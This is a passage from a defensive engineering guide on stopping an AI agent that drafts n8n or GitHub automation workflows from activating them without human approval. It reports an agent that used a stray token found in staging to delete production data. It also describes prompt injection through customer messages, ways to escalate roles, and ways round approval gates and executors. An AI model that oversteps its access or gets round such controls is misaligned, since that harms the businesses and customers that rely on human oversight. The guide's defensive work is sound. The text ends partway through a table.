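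n8n has recently added a further control. Since n8n released version 2.44 in October 2026, administrators have been able to set rules, for one project or the whole installation, on which kinds of step users can add, publish and run. The retailer could use such a rule to bar steps that execute server commands or call n8n's own interface from the project where the agent works. In version 3.4.1, released in November, n8n added a settings page where administrators can restrict types of credential too. A restriction by type is too coarse to separate the test payment account from the real one, since both would use the same type of credential.

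### Changing what a live workflow depends on

Publishing locks a workflow's steps, but not everything they read. Suppose the retailer keeps a data table of customers who are exempt from the 200-euro limit, and the refund workflow checks it for each request. An agent that can call `add_data_table_rows` could add a customer to the table, and that customer's next large request would go through without anyone publishing a change to the workflow.

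Variables and credentials raise the same problem. For example, someone who can edit a credential can point an approved workflow at a different account. On Workato, Builders can edit project properties, which are values that recipes in a project share. On n8n, the agent should also not have permission to edit the live workflow, because n8n automatically republishes a workflow when only its settings change.

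Changes to n8n's assistants can take effect just as directly. Their reusable instructions, called skills, are stored separately, and updating a skill changes the text for every assistant that uses it, unless the assistant's owner has fixed it to a saved version. Connecting a published assistant to a Slack or Telegram channel also takes effect immediately. An agent that can edit skills therefore has a form of activation permission, even though none of the tools involved has "publish" in its name.

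n8n handles sub-workflows better. A sub-workflow is one that another workflow calls as a step, such as a shared routine for looking up orders. n8n tells users to publish any sub-workflow that others refer to. According to a reply in the forum thread *How to invoke sub- workflow in project without publishing it?*, production runs have used only the published version since release 2.3.0, while manual runs use the draft. Editing the routine thus leaves the refund workflow alone until somebody publishes the edit. But whoever may publish the routine can change how refunds work, so the permission to publish it should be as hard to obtain as the permission to publish the refund workflow.

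An administrator can find these dependencies by listing everything each step of the live workflow reads from outside it. The agent should have at most read access to these. It is simpler to keep very important values inside the workflow. If the 200-euro limit is part of a step, changing it requires publishing the workflow again. Storing the limit in a table makes it easier for staff to adjust, but also lets anyone else with write access to the table change it.

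### Changing one's own role

All these restrictions fail if the agent can edit the role that contains them. n8n's *Create custom instance roles* warns of three ways users can gain more access. A user who may manage all roles can add permissions to their own. A user who may manage only project roles can do the same within a project if they hold a custom role there. A user who may manage members can invite an account they control and make it an administrator. The `user:changeRole` scope in n8n's API is similarly dangerous because it allows changing any user's role across the installation.

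An agent that builds refund workflows needs none of these rights. Probably no one would grant them deliberately, but broad roles include them. For example, project admins on n8n can assign custom roles to project members, so making the agent a project admin to save time would let it influence who may publish.

An agent can also gain permissions when someone edits a role it shares. If the agent and a human developer both have the role "Workflow developer", a colleague may add `workflow:publish` so that the developer can fix something urgent, and the agent will gain that permission too. The agent should have its own role, with a name such as "Refund agent, drafts only", so that anyone editing the role can easily see what the change would allow.

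### Switching a workflow off

The retailer might want its agent to stop the refund workflow overnight if the payments look wrong. On n8n, it can't give the agent permission to stop the workflow without also letting it start the workflow. The right to unpublish comes automatically with `workflow:publish`, and the role editor has no separate checkbox for it. The API key scope `workflow:activate` also covers both activating and deactivating, and Workato combines starting and stopping in one privilege.

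Archiving is a second way to switch off a workflow. According to n8n's *Release notes*, archiving an assistant unpublishes it, and archiving works the same way for workflows. An agent without `workflow:publish` may therefore still be able to stop a live workflow with `archive_workflow`. But this is a poor way to let an agent stop workflows, because the API key scope that permits archiving, `workflow:delete`, also permits deleting workflows permanently.

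A small service could provide the missing division. It would hold the right to publish and unpublish workflows, but the agent could only ask it to stop the refund workflow, and it would alert an employee each time. A customer could still plant an instruction that tricks the agent into stopping refunds, but this would only delay them. The service should refuse to stop a workflow that screens payments for fraud. A retailer that doesn't want to build anything can have the agent alert an employee who holds the publisher role, but some bad refunds will go out before the employee responds.

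Stopping a workflow is different from stopping a run already under way, and n8n's API has a separate scope for stopping a run, `execution:stop`. If someone stops a run after it pays a refund but before it records the payment, the refund will be missing from the retailer's books.

Restarting the workflow should require the same decision as starting it the first time. An employee who has stopped the refund workflow for an hour may assume that publishing it again restores the version that was running. Unless they select that version, they publish the current draft, including any edits since the last approval.

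### Permissions for the refund agent

On an n8n Enterprise plan, the retailer can apply all this with two projects. The agent builds and tests in a drafts project, whose only payment credential belongs to the test account. When a draft is ready, an administrator copies it into a live project and attaches the real payment credential. An employee with the publisher role then examines that copy and decides whether to publish it. The administrator should attach the credential before this review so that the employee sees the workflow with the credential it will use.

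This arrangement takes a few minutes of an administrator's time for every change, even a trivial one. If the agent produces several drafts a day, the administrator may become the bottleneck that HubSpot's customers complained about. The arrangement prevents the agent from activating automations, but because the administrator can also publish, it doesn't stop a careless administrator from skipping the employee. The administrator keeps any rights in the table below that neither the agent nor the publisher has.

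| Permission on n8n | Agent in the drafts project | Agent in the live project | Publisher in the live project |
|---|---|---|---|
| View the project and its workflows (`project:read`, `workflow:read`) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Create and edit workflows (`workflow:create`, `workflow:update`) | Yes | No | No |
| Run workflows (`workflow:execute`) | Yes, with the test payment account | No | No |
| Publish and unpublish (`workflow:publish`) | No | No | Yes |
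| Delete workflows (`workflow:delete`) | No | No | No |
| Transfer workflows between projects (`workflow:move`) | No | No | No |
| View credentials, without their secrets (`credential:read`) | Yes, test credentials only | No | Yes |
| Create, edit or share credentials | No | No | No |
| Change data tables and variables | Yes, test data only | No | No |
| Manage roles, members or other users' API keys | No | No | No |

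## Keeping the activation credential out of the agent's reach

The roles in the table restrict the refund agent only while it uses its own account, because n8n checks what a key permits but can't identify who is using it. Even with an approval screen, anyone who holds the activation credential can make a workflow live.

Building the approval into the agent itself is an easy mistake to make. Suppose the retailer's agent posts a message in the staff chat, waits for an employee to reply, and then calls `publish_workflow` with its own key. The platform never receives the reply, so the call would succeed even if the agent hadn't asked, or had taken "looks good, let's talk on Monday" as consent. If the agent could still publish with the approval system switched off, nothing is enforcing the approval.

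### Where to put the credential

The cheapest option is to rely on the platform's own permissions, as in the two-project arrangement on n8n. The retailer has to trust the platform to enforce its roles and the administrators not to loosen them. This option takes some setup time and, on n8n, requires an Enterprise plan. Failures tend to go unnoticed, for example when a colleague adds a permission to a shared role or leaves a stronger key in a file. It suits a platform with a separate activation scope and an agent that runs on a machine with no other credentials.

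A proxy is a program that sits between the agent and the platform. The agent has no platform key and sends its calls to the proxy, which adds the key to the calls it permits and refuses the rest. The retailer could set the proxy to allow calls that create and edit drafts, but hold `publish_workflow` until an employee approves it. This separates permission to create from permission to activate even if the platform doesn't, and the agent still sees the result of each call and can correct its errors.

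The retailer then has to trust the proxy's rules to cover every call correctly. Flowable's `publish_write` can both request and approve a publication, so the proxy would have to inspect the arguments as well as the tool's name. On a platform that publishes whenever someone saves, it would have to treat saving as activation. The rules should list the permitted calls and refuse everything else, including any tool that an upgrade adds. The main drawback is having to keep the rules up to date. The retailer also has to block every network route around the proxy, and the agent can't work while the proxy is down. A proxy suits an agent that needs to work closely with a platform whose permissions are too coarse.

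A proxy can hide a key from an agent without limiting what the agent does with it. GitHub runs some of its agents behind a proxy that holds the key for the AI model. Its *Security Architecture* says this proxy is not a "caller-authentication boundary" for code already running alongside the agent, so any program there may be able to send requests through it. If a proxy holds the publishing key and publishes on request, a refund agent that follows a planted instruction can publish without stealing the key.

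An executor is a separate program that alone holds the activation credential. The agent has no connection to the live system. It leaves a written request, which the executor carries out once the checks have passed. The retailer has to trust the executor's code and everyone who can change it. Someone has to build and run the executor, and the agent learns only later whether the activation worked. An executor fails if it accepts requests that are too broad, or if it runs something the agent wrote while the executor holds the credential. An executor is worth the trouble for a workflow that moves real money, but excessive for one that posts the canteen menu.

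### GitHub Agentic Workflows step by step

GitHub has built an executor into one of its products. Its automation service, GitHub Actions, runs workflows in response to events in a repository, where a team keeps a project's code. GitHub Agentic Workflows adds an AI agent to a workflow. It became generally available on 28 October 2026, as Rojas reported in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (2026).

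GitHub's *Under the hood* explains why the company didn't run an agent inside an ordinary Actions workflow. The parts of such a workflow share one machine, where keys are stored in environment variables and configuration files that every process can read. An agent misled by a planted instruction could find the keys and post them in a public comment. GitHub therefore assumed that the agent would try to read and write things it shouldn't.

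Suppose a team asks an agent to investigate a bug report and propose a fix. The agent opens a pull request, a set of changes that colleagues can inspect before someone merges it into the main code. In many teams, merging also deploys the change, so a pull request is like a draft and merging is like activation.

The run consists of several jobs, each with its own permissions. The first jobs check the role of the person who triggered the run and clean up the bug report's text, for instance by removing links to untrusted sites. The agent then starts in a container, an isolated compartment of the machine. It can read from GitHub but not write to it, and a firewall lets it reach only sites on an approved list. The proxy holds the key for the AI model, and a separate gateway holds the keys for the agent's tools.

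When the agent calls the tool for opening a pull request, the tool only checks the form of the request and adds a line to a file, despite its name. The agent gets back an identifier, which confirms only that the request is on record, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*. (GitHub calls the permitted kinds of request "safe outputs".) Once the agent has finished, its job uploads the file to GitHub's storage. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) forbids passing requests through environment variables, network connections or shared folders, because those channels lack the storage system's access controls and ability to reveal tampering.

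Next, a detection job gives the file, the proposed code and the original instructions to a second AI agent, which looks for leaked secrets and malicious changes. This agent has no write access and can only pass or fail what it reviews. By default it uses the same AI engine as the first agent, with a different prompt, so text that deceived the first may well deceive the second. Teams can add conventional security scanners, which don't share that weakness.

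Only then does a job with write permission start. It runs fixed code. The specification prescribes the order of its work:

1. Check the form of each request.
2. Count the requests of each type.
3. Clean the text.
4. Filter the links.
5. Confirm that the agent may write to the repository it has named.
6. Resolve references from one request to another.
7. Call GitHub to make the change.

If the workflow's author has allowed three new issues (entries in a repository's task list) and the agent asks for four, the job rejects all four. A request that fails any check doesn't reach the last step. The job should also have no more permission than its requests need, so a job that only creates issues can't change code. According to GitHub's guide to permissions, this separation requires one extra job per run.

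Even an agent that an attacker fully controls can therefore submit only the kinds of request the author has allowed. The remaining risk, according to the specification, is that a request can look legitimate, stay within every limit and still be wrong in its context. An example would be a refund workflow that pays customers before they have returned the goods.

The protections also depend on how the author configures the workflow. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that they don't cover direct write permissions or custom jobs. An author who gives the agent's job write permission bypasses the executor. GitHub's earlier guide, *Security Best Practices*, recommends a strict mode for production that blocks such permissions.

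### Where a person can approve

By default, nobody approves the write. If the detection job finds nothing, the write job carries out every permitted request that passes its checks. Even if the author configures no requests, the agent can create one issue per run. The lack of approval is reasonable for issues and pull requests, since someone still has to act on an issue or merge a pull request.

But an author can also turn on an experimental option that lets the agent request a merge, which takes effect once certain policy checks pass. Another option lets the agent submit code reviews, including approvals unless the author restricts them. If a team switches on both and its repository rules accept the agent's approval, code could reach the main version without a person seeing it. GitHub recommends allowing agents only to comment. The earlier guide stated that GitHub Actions "cannot approve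 or merge PRs, ensuring human involvement", so a team that relied on this should check its settings.

The earlier guide also describes a `manual-approval` setting, which requires a person to approve the run before it starts. That person sees the task but not the result, so the setting is little help in deciding whether a particular change should go live.

GitHub's FAQ describes a better place for the human checkpoint, between detection and writing. The workflow author adds a gate job and attaches it to a protected environment, which can hold secrets and list required reviewers. GitHub itself pauses the job until one of them approves, so the agent can't skip the review. The reviewer sees output that has already passed the automatic scan. The gate job can also request approval from an outside system, such as a company's policy engine. If that system denies the request or doesn't respond, the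 write job never runs.

The author must also make the write job wait for approval by adding the line `needs: [approval-gate]` to the settings for safe outputs. Without that line, the reviewer would still receive a request and could approve it, but the write job would not depend on the answer.

GitHub seems ambivalent about such gates. Its specification lists manual approval among the inadequate traditional remedies because it creates bottlenecks, "defeating automation's purpose". That objection is fair for comments on bug reports, since an agent may write dozens in a day, but it is much less convincing for activations, where one approval covers every later run.

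### An executor for the refund workflow

Suppose the retailer's platform has the problem the IBM customer described, where any account that can build workflows can also publish them. Any key that let the agent build workflows in the live system would also let it publish them, so the retailer gives the agent no key to that system.

GitHub's *Custom Safe Outputs* contains a usable model. A custom job holds the secret for an outside service, and the agent only fills in a form with defined fields. In GitHub's simplest example, the agent supplies the text of a Slack message and the job, which holds the secret, posts it. The retailer could run its executor as a custom job of this kind or as a small service of its own. Activation would go as follows:

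1. The agent builds and tests the refund workflow on a separate installation of the platform, where the only payment credential belongs to a test account. It exports the finished workflow as a file.
2. The agent submits the file with a short explanation. The form has no field for the platform's address, the workflow to replace or the payment credential, because the executor's own settings fix all of these.
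3. An automatic check reads the file. It refuses any type of step that isn't on a list, any web address other than the payment company's, and any refund limit above 200 euros.
4. An employee examines the workflow and decides.
5. The executor imports the file that the employee approved, attaches the real payment credential, publishes the workflow and records the result.

The fields left out of the form in step 2 matter most. If the form let the agent name the workflow to replace, a planted instruction could make the agent overwrite the workflow that screens payments for fraud. If it let the agent supply a whole API call, the agent could do anything the executor's key allows without seeing the key. GitHub likewise lets the agent choose which issue or pull request to change only if the author has explicitly allowed it with a wildcard.

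A retailer that builds this on GitHub has to make sure the approval requirement covers the job that publishes the refund workflow. The FAQ's recipe makes the built-in write job wait for approval, but the publishing job is a custom one and could run without waiting. To prevent this, the author can make the custom job depend on the built-in job or place it in the protected environment. GitHub also has a single setting that puts all safe-output jobs in a protected environment, but that setting also covers a job that runs before the agent starts. The employee may therefore get two approval requests, one to let the agent begin and one to let the result go live, and shouldn't confuse them.

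The separate installation also makes faults that appear only in production slower to fix, because the agent can't see how the workflow behaves there. The retailer could give the agent a copy of the error log with customers' details removed. The copy should also leave out text written by customers, which could contain planted instructions.

### Storing and issuing the credential

The activation credential belongs in a secret store that only the executor can read. On GitHub, if the key is stored in a protected environment, a job can access it only after reviewers approve that job. Storing it for the whole repository makes it available to other workflows, including those with no approval gate. The retailer should also search for older copies of the key, because an agent could use one that a developer pasted into a test script, as happened with the stray token at PocketOS.

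Anyone who can edit the executor's code can make it print the key or skip the approval, so the agent must not have that access. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, special rules apply by default when an agent proposes changes to its own instruction files or to a repository's security configuration. The retailer should protect the executor's code and settings in the same way.

Short-lived tokens reduce the damage from a leak. The executor keeps no permanent key. It requests a token when it has an approved activation to carry out, and the token expires soon afterwards. GitHub can issue such tokens on demand and revoke them automatically. A job can also prove its identity to an outside service and receive a token in return, without any stored key. But a token can still be misused while it is valid, and the deletion at PocketOS took only nine seconds. Anyone who can request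 a token can get one, so the retailer has to guard the right to request tokens as carefully as the tokens themselves. If the platform issues only permanent keys, the retailer can at least replace them regularly.

Like the agent, the executor needs its own service account (an account for a program rather than a person). If it borrows an administrator's account, the platform's log will attribute every activation to the administrator, and nobody can disable the executor without locking the administrator out.

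Reading and writing should also have separate credentials, though GitHub's examples differ on this. In its example for Notion, a note-taking service, the agent's tool for reading pages and the job that writes comments share a token, so only a list of permitted tools prevents the agent from writing. For its project boards, GitHub suggests one token for reading and another for writing. That is safer because a flaw in the reading tool can't be used to change anything. If the refund agent needs to look at live workflows, it should have a read-only key. If the platform doesn't offer one, the agent should instead get a copy of the workflows that the executor exports each night.

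### Whether the executor becomes a single point of failure

An obvious objection is that the retailer relies entirely on one program. If that program breaks, no automation can go live, and an attacker who takes it over can activate any automation.

An executor outage is less worrying because the platform keeps running live workflows and the agent can go on drafting, so only new activations have to wait. For urgent cases, the retailer can keep a separate employee account that can publish and alerts a manager whenever someone uses it. Employees should also be able to stop a workflow directly on the platform, because a faulty refund workflow might need stopping while the executor is down.

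A takeover is more serious, and a single bug in the executor could indeed affect every activation. But without an executor, the power to activate would belong to an agent that reads customers' messages and can act on a sentence in one of them. The executor can be a short program that reads a form and a file and contains no language model. Its owners can review every line, which nobody can do with an agent's reasoning.

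A short program can still be vulnerable. GitHub's specification describes an attack on its own design. The agent can write to a folder where a program holding a GitHub token later works, so an attacker could plant a configuration file there to try to make the program run a command or send changes to the wrong repository. GitHub lists several defences, such as consulting a list of folders drawn up in advance, but concedes that a planted file could still redirect the program to a different folder. The refund executor should therefore never work in a folder the agent can write to, and it should treat the exported workflow as data, without running any scripts in it.

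The retailer can also limit what an attacker could do after taking over the executor. If the platform allows it, the executor's account should have access only to the refund project, and not to the workflows that pay suppliers. The platform should send its log to a system that the executor can't alter, with an alert whenever a workflow goes live without a matching approval. The alert would also reveal an activation made with a stolen key, but only after the workflow had gone live.

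An attacker who controls the executor can still skip the approval, because the platform accepts the executor's credential alone. If one wrong activation could ruin the business, the platform should require a second credential that the executor doesn't hold. On Workato, for instance, the executor could submit a deployment that needs a reviewer's approval before it takes effect. A platform that can't separate building from publishing probably can't require a second credential either, which is a good reason not to run large payments on it.

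## Writing the gate's rule: environment, role and change ticket

Whether the retailer relies on n8n's own roles, a proxy or an executor, somebody has to write down when an activation may go ahead. The approval gate can apply a short rule:

*Allow an activation only if the environment, the approver's role, the review status and the change ticket all pass. Refuse it in every other case.*

The environment is where the workflow would go live, such as staging or production. A review passes only if it covers the exact version going live. A change ticket is a record in a change-management system that describes and authorises one change.

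Logicians call such a rule a conjunction. If E, R, V and T stand for the checks on environment, role, review and ticket, then

Allow = E ∧ R ∧ V ∧ T

where ∧ means "and". One failure is enough for a refusal, however well the request does on everything else. A gate that added up points instead would let a senior approver make up for a missing ticket. A conjunction also makes refusals easy to explain, because the gate can report which check failed.

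Each check catches mistakes that the others miss. A careful reviewer of the refund workflow can still miss that it is about to go live on the wrong installation. Even a faultless workflow with the right approver could go live on the evening when the finance team is closing the year's accounts and wants no new payments, so the change ticket gives them a chance to object.

The rule combines two controls from NIST's SP 800-53. Under the first, CM-3, an organisation decides which types of configuration change it controls, reviews each proposal, approves or rejects it, and keeps a record (CSF Tools, *CM-3*). An enhancement to CM-3 calls for automated mechanisms that "prohibit changes to the system until designated approvals are received" (SPARTA, *CM-3(1)*). NIST includes this enhancement only in its baseline for high-impact systems, so most retailers would be adopting it by choice. The second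 control, CM-5, covers who may make changes and is in the low, moderate and high baselines (STIGViewer, *Access Restrictions for Change*). According to NIST's list of changes, the August 2025 release of the catalogue altered neither control.

### Looking up the facts

Suppose the agent's request to activate the refund workflow states that the target is staging, that an employee has approved it and that the ticket is in order. An agent that has misread its task, or followed a planted instruction, can write those statements as easily as true ones. The gate should therefore use the request only to learn what the agent wants, and look up every fact in the system that owns it:

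- The environment comes from the gate's own settings, which contain the address of the installation it is about to change.
- The approver's role comes from the platform or the company's staff directory.
- The review status comes from the system where the reviewer recorded the decision.
- The ticket's status comes from the change-management system.

The request may still contain a ticket number, because the gate needs to know which record to fetch.

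A lookup can also fail to give an answer, for example because the directory is down or the ticket's environment field is empty. Each check therefore has three possible results: pass, fail and unknown. The gate should treat unknown as a refusal. Logging the two kinds of refusal separately helps, since an employee can retry after an unknown result but has to correct something after a failure.

Software that fills in a missing fact with a default can change the wrong system. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-45707* describes such a flaw in n8n-MCP, a program that connects AI assistants to n8n. When several customers shared one copy of the program, each request was supposed to carry the address and key of the customer's own n8n installation. If either was missing, the program silently used the operator's instead, so a customer could make management calls on the operator's installation. Version 2.51.2 fixed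 the flaw. A gate that assumes "production" or "staging" when the target is missing would have the same weakness.

GitHub has a milder version of this problem in a setting that restricts which branches, or parallel versions of the code, can deploy to an environment. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* explains that an administrator can limit deployment to protected branches, but that every branch can still deploy if the repository has none. Administrators can avoid this by naming the production branch in the setting.

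### Different rules for different environments

In development, the agent should be free to activate workflows. Some faults, such as a schedule that fires at the wrong hour, appear only when a workflow is live, and an agent that needs approval for each attempt would take far longer to find them. On a development installation, the gate can treat the role, review and ticket checks as passed. This is safe only if the installation has no real payment key, no real customer data and no way to email customers.

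In the two-project arrangement on n8n, the agent could not publish workflows, even in the drafts project. This restriction still makes sense when drafts and live workflows share an installation, because an administrator can mistakenly make a credential available to all projects. The agent can have more freedom in a separate development installation.

In production, all four checks apply in full. GitHub lets an administrator attach different protection rules to each environment, up to six at a time. A rule can require a reviewer, restrict the branch, or impose a wait of up to 30 days. It can also leave the decision to an outside system, although GitHub still labels this type a public preview. On the Free, Pro and Team plans, required reviewers work only in public repositories. The retailer is unlikely to want its refund workflow in a public repository, so it would need GitHub Enterprise.

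Workato has Development, Test and Production environments, and a company must enable deployment in both the source and the target. The retailer can therefore keep Production closed to deployments without changing what people may do in Development.

### Protected instances on n8n

n8n builds its environments on Git, a system for storing versions of files. The retailer would run one n8n installation, or instance, for development and another for production. Someone pushes a workflow from the development instance to Git, and an owner or administrator of the production instance pulls it in. (n8n's *Environments (Classic)* describes this method, which needs a Business or Enterprise plan. A newer version is in preview for Enterprise customers.)

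An administrator can mark the production instance as protected, which stops users editing workflows there. The instance can then pull from Git but not push. Since version 2.47.0, n8n has also limited MCP on a protected instance to tools it labels as read-only and production runs of live workflows. This should block `publish_workflow`, so an agent connected through MCP could not activate anything. A retailer on an older version shouldn't count on this block. A retailer should also check whether the ordinary programming interface blocks the same calls.

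Pulling changes can also activate workflows. According to n8n's *Push and pull changes*, whoever pulls can choose to publish nothing, only the workflows that are already live, or everything. The editor always defaults to publishing nothing, but a program that pulls through the API can choose to publish everything each time. If the retailer's script did this, the agent's new workflows would go live without any call to a publishing tool. The gate therefore has to cover pulls as well as the publish command.

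n8n's *Tutorial* includes a GitHub Actions job that pulls automatically whenever someone adds work to the production branch. The job doesn't ask n8n to publish, so the example is harmless as printed. But it doesn't name a GitHub environment either, so no environment protection rule applies to it. If the retailer adds automatic publishing, merging a change on GitHub will activate the workflow with no further check. The retailer should attach the job to a protected environment first. It should also use separate branches for development and production, because on a single shared branch every push from development would trigger the pull.

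Even a pull that publishes nothing can alter production. If someone has archived a workflow in Git, the pull switches it off. If a data table exists in production but not in Git, a pull with the "force" option deletes the table and all its rows without a confirmation prompt. A retailer that keeps its list of exempt customers in such a table could lose the list during a routine update.

Some things can still be changed in a protected instance. In a forum post, *Protected Instance Limitations on Staging (Self‑Hosted Business)*, a user reported that members of a protected instance couldn't change data tables but could still edit and update credentials. This is one report from one setup, but if the same holds in production, an employee could still redirect the approved workflow's payments by editing its credentials. An administrator can also remove the protection by clearing a box in the settings.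 The retailer should limit the number of administrators and require a separate change ticket for clearing that box.

### Staging with production credentials

Staging is supposed to resemble production without affecting customers, so many companies apply lighter rules there. That would be a mistake for the refund workflow if staging holds the real payment key, because activating the workflow there would pay real refunds. PocketOS's agent was working in staging when it found a token that worked in both environments and used it to delete production data.

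n8n doesn't copy secrets between instances. It stores only a credential's identifier, name and type in Git, and someone enters the secret by hand on each instance. This keeps the real key out of Git, but an employee who needs staging to work before a deadline may paste in the production key. Both instances would then show a credential called "Payments", just as they would if one of them held a test key.

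The gate should decide how strictly to treat an environment by what that environment's credentials can reach. The gate can't read the key, but an administrator can ask the payment company which account it belongs to and record the answer with a date. Until someone has confirmed that staging uses the test account, the gate should apply production rules to staging. A more durable solution is to keep the keys in an external vault with a separate section for each environment, so that staging can't access the production section. n8n recommends a vault when environments need different credentials.

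This will annoy people who want to try something quickly. They can get the lighter rules back by replacing the key, which is much better than adding an exception to the gate.

### Who may request and who may approve

Requesting an activation needs little authority, since a request does nothing on its own. The agent and any employee who builds workflows can make requests. The retailer may still want to limit the number of requests, because one malfunctioning agent could fill the approvers' inboxes. GitHub is stricter with its agentic workflows, which by default run only for users with write access to the repository.

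The approver must hold a named role that neither the agent nor any other program holds. The gate should check the approver's role at approval and again at activation. If an employee approves the refund workflow on Monday and loses the role by moving to another department on Wednesday, an activation scheduled for Friday needs a new approver.

The approver must not be the person who asked for the change. In October 2023, GitHub added an option to stop required reviewers from approving deployments they started themselves (GitHub, *Actions*, 2023). An administrator has to turn it on for each environment. GitHub also lets administrators bypass an environment's protection rules by default, and the retailer should switch that off for production.

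An agent makes self-approval harder to detect. Suppose Lena, an employee with the right to approve activations, tells the agent to build the refund workflow, and the agent requests activation from its own account. GitHub's ban on self-approval applies to the user who started the deployment, which is the agent, so Lena could approve a change she ordered. Even with good intentions, she may not notice that the agent misunderstood her instructions about the refund policy, because she knows what she meant and may read the workflow that way.

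GitHub has closed this gap for code that its Copilot agent writes. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, an employee who asks Copilot for a change can approve the resulting pull request, but that approval doesn't count towards the required number, so someone else has to approve it too. The retailer's gate should apply the same rule by identifying everyone who gave the agent instructions for a request and disregarding their approvals.

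The gate can get those names from the system that starts the agent's sessions if employees log in to it individually. n8n's version history is another source because it lists each saved version's authors. This helps identify a colleague who edited the agent's draft by hand and then wants to approve it. But n8n may delete old versions, and the history doesn't show who instructed an agent that has its own account. If the agent connects with Lena's personal token instead, n8n can't distinguish the agent's edits from Lena's. When the gate can't establish who made or requested a change, the role check should return "unknown" and the activation should wait.

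Companies also have to decide whether an AI reviewer's approval counts. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), Copilot can submit an approval that counts towards the required number. The feature is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. GitHub withdraws the approval if anyone adds new code afterwards, as it does with a human reviewer's. Counting an AI approval seems reasonable for corrections to a help page. For the refund workflow, the gate should count only approvals from people, since planted text could mislead both the agent that builds the workflow and the agent that reviews it.

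Even when requesters can't approve their own workflows, one careless approver can still activate a faulty one. GitHub lets a company list up to six people or teams as reviewers, but only one of them has to approve. For large payments, a stronger measure is NIST's CM-5(4), which Open Security Architecture summarises as dual authorization for implementing changes. Requiring two approvers besides the requester would be excessive for refunds under 200 euros, but it would suit a workflow that pays suppliers.

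### Standard, normal and emergency changes

Many large companies manage changes in ServiceNow, a platform for running IT services. It divides changes into three types, following ITIL, a widely used set of practices. ServiceNow's *Change types* describes a separate approval route for each type.

A standard change is common and low-risk, and it follows a fixed procedure that has worked before. The company approves the procedure once, usually as a template, and later changes of the same kind need no approval. A normal change goes through two levels of approval, which can include colleagues with technical knowledge and a change advisory board, a group that assesses planned changes for the whole organisation. An emergency change has to happen as soon as possible, for example to end a major incident, so it skips the colleagues' review and goes straight to the board's approvers.

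The first activation of the refund workflow is clearly a normal change, because the retailer has never run it and it spends money. Later edits are harder to classify. Fixing a typo in the email to customers might qualify as a standard change, but altering the refund limit shouldn't. Auburn University's training material limits standard changes to those that do not directly alter user or business data, which is a useful dividing line. By that rule, no edit to the payment step could be standard, however often the retailer had made similar edits.

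The distinction matters more when an agent is involved. Standard changes are pre-approved, so an agent that can open a ticket from an approved template gets a valid ticket without anyone looking at its request. For workflows that move money, the gate should therefore refuse standard tickets, or accept only those from templates that someone has checked for this purpose.

An employee's review checks whether the workflow is right, but the retailer also needs a ticket to establish whether the business wants the change now and to inform the people it affects. If the same employee completes the review and the ticket in one sitting, the ticket adds little beyond a record. A workflow that posts the canteen menu doesn't need a ticket. A small retailer without ServiceNow could use a simple register with the same fields, as long as the agent can't write to it.

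### Matching the ticket to the activation

A ticket number such as CHG0041877 proves nothing by itself. If a gate checks only that the number consists of "CHG" and seven digits, ten million different numbers will pass. A language model can easily produce one, perhaps because it has seen a similar number in an old email and a form required it to enter something. Even a real number may belong to a ticket for replacing a printer. The gate should make five checks, in this order:

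1. **The ticket exists.** The gate looks up the number in the change-management system with its own account, which can read tickets but not change them.
2. **The right people have approved it.** The gate reads the current status, since an approver may have withdrawn consent or cancelled the ticket after the agent last looked.
3. **The ticket names this workflow and this environment.** The gate compares identifiers in dedicated fields. It doesn't search the description for words such as "refund", which might match several workflows.
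4. **The time is inside the ticket's window.** The gate uses its own clock at the moment of activation. Both systems must agree on the time zone, or a window that opens at 22:00 may be an hour or two off.
5. **Nobody has used the ticket before.** One ticket authorises one activation, so the gate records each ticket that it accepts.

The check that marks the ticket as used comes last because it is the only one that changes anything. If it ran before the time window check, a request that arrived ten minutes early would waste a valid ticket.

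Two requests can arrive with the same ticket at almost the same moment. If the gate checks that the ticket is unused, publishes the workflow, and only then records the use, both requests may pass. It should check the ticket and record its use in one indivisible step before publishing. If publishing then fails, for example because a credential is missing, the gate can check which version is live in n8n and release the ticket once it has confirmed that the live version hasn't changed.

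Ready-made integrations cover some of these checks. CloudBees' *Query a ServiceNow change request for approval* describes a step for a deployment pipeline, the automated series of jobs that puts software into use. The user supplies a ticket number, and the step repeatedly looks up the ticket until its status or approval field has the expected value. This confirms that the ticket exists and is approved, but the step doesn't compare the ticket with what is being deployed, so the approved printer ticket would pass. The retailer would have to add the other checks.

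ServiceNow's gate for GitHub avoids the problem of a borrowed ticket number because the pipeline opens a new ticket for each deployment. An administrator first installs ServiceNow's app and selects it as a protection rule for the production environment. One pipeline job creates the ticket and names the environment and the deployment job that has to wait. ServiceNow lets the deployment job continue only after someone has approved the ticket and moved it to the "Implement" state. GitHub then records who approved it and when.

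This design connects the ticket to one deployment from the beginning, so neither the agent nor an employee has to type a number. Approvers still need to know what they are approving. If the ticket contains only the word "Deploy", someone who sees twenty of them a day can't easily tell a new payment rule from a changed email. The pipeline should fill in the workflow's identifier and a link to the review, taking both from its own settings rather than the agent's text.

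### If the agent can open or approve tickets

Letting the agent open normal tickets is mostly harmless and saves employees some typing. The main risk is that approvers will read only the agent's description, which will repeat any misunderstanding the agent has of the refund policy. The ticket should therefore show which fields the agent wrote.

The agent must not be able to edit a ticket after its approval. Suppose the board approves a ticket for the newsletter workflow, and the agent then changes the workflow identifier to the refund workflow's. Every check in the list would still pass. The change-management system should lock the workflow, environment and time window when someone approves the ticket. If it can't, the gate should refuse any ticket whose fields have changed since approval.

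If the agent can approve tickets, the ticket check gives no protection, because the agent can satisfy it itself. The rule then depends only on the role and the review. An agent that also works on the IT help desk may have permission to approve tickets through a broad ServiceNow role. The administrator should also look for less obvious ways the agent could satisfy the check. An agent that can edit the templates for standard changes can approve a class of changes in advance, and one that can raise an incident to the highest priority may be able to open the emergency route.

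### Eight requests for the refund workflow

In these hypothetical requests, Lena told the agent to build the refund workflow. Lena, Omar and Ines are all generally allowed to approve activations. In the "Role" column, "pass" means the approver has the right role and didn't ask for the change. The development installation holds only the test payment account.

| Request | Environment | Role | Review | Ticket | Verdict and reason |
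|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent activates a draft in development. | Pass | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | **Allow.** No real money or customers are within reach. |
| 2. The agent activates the same draft on staging, where someone has entered the real payment key. | Production rules apply | Fail | Fail | Fail | **Refuse.** The workflow could pay real refunds, and nobody has approved it. |
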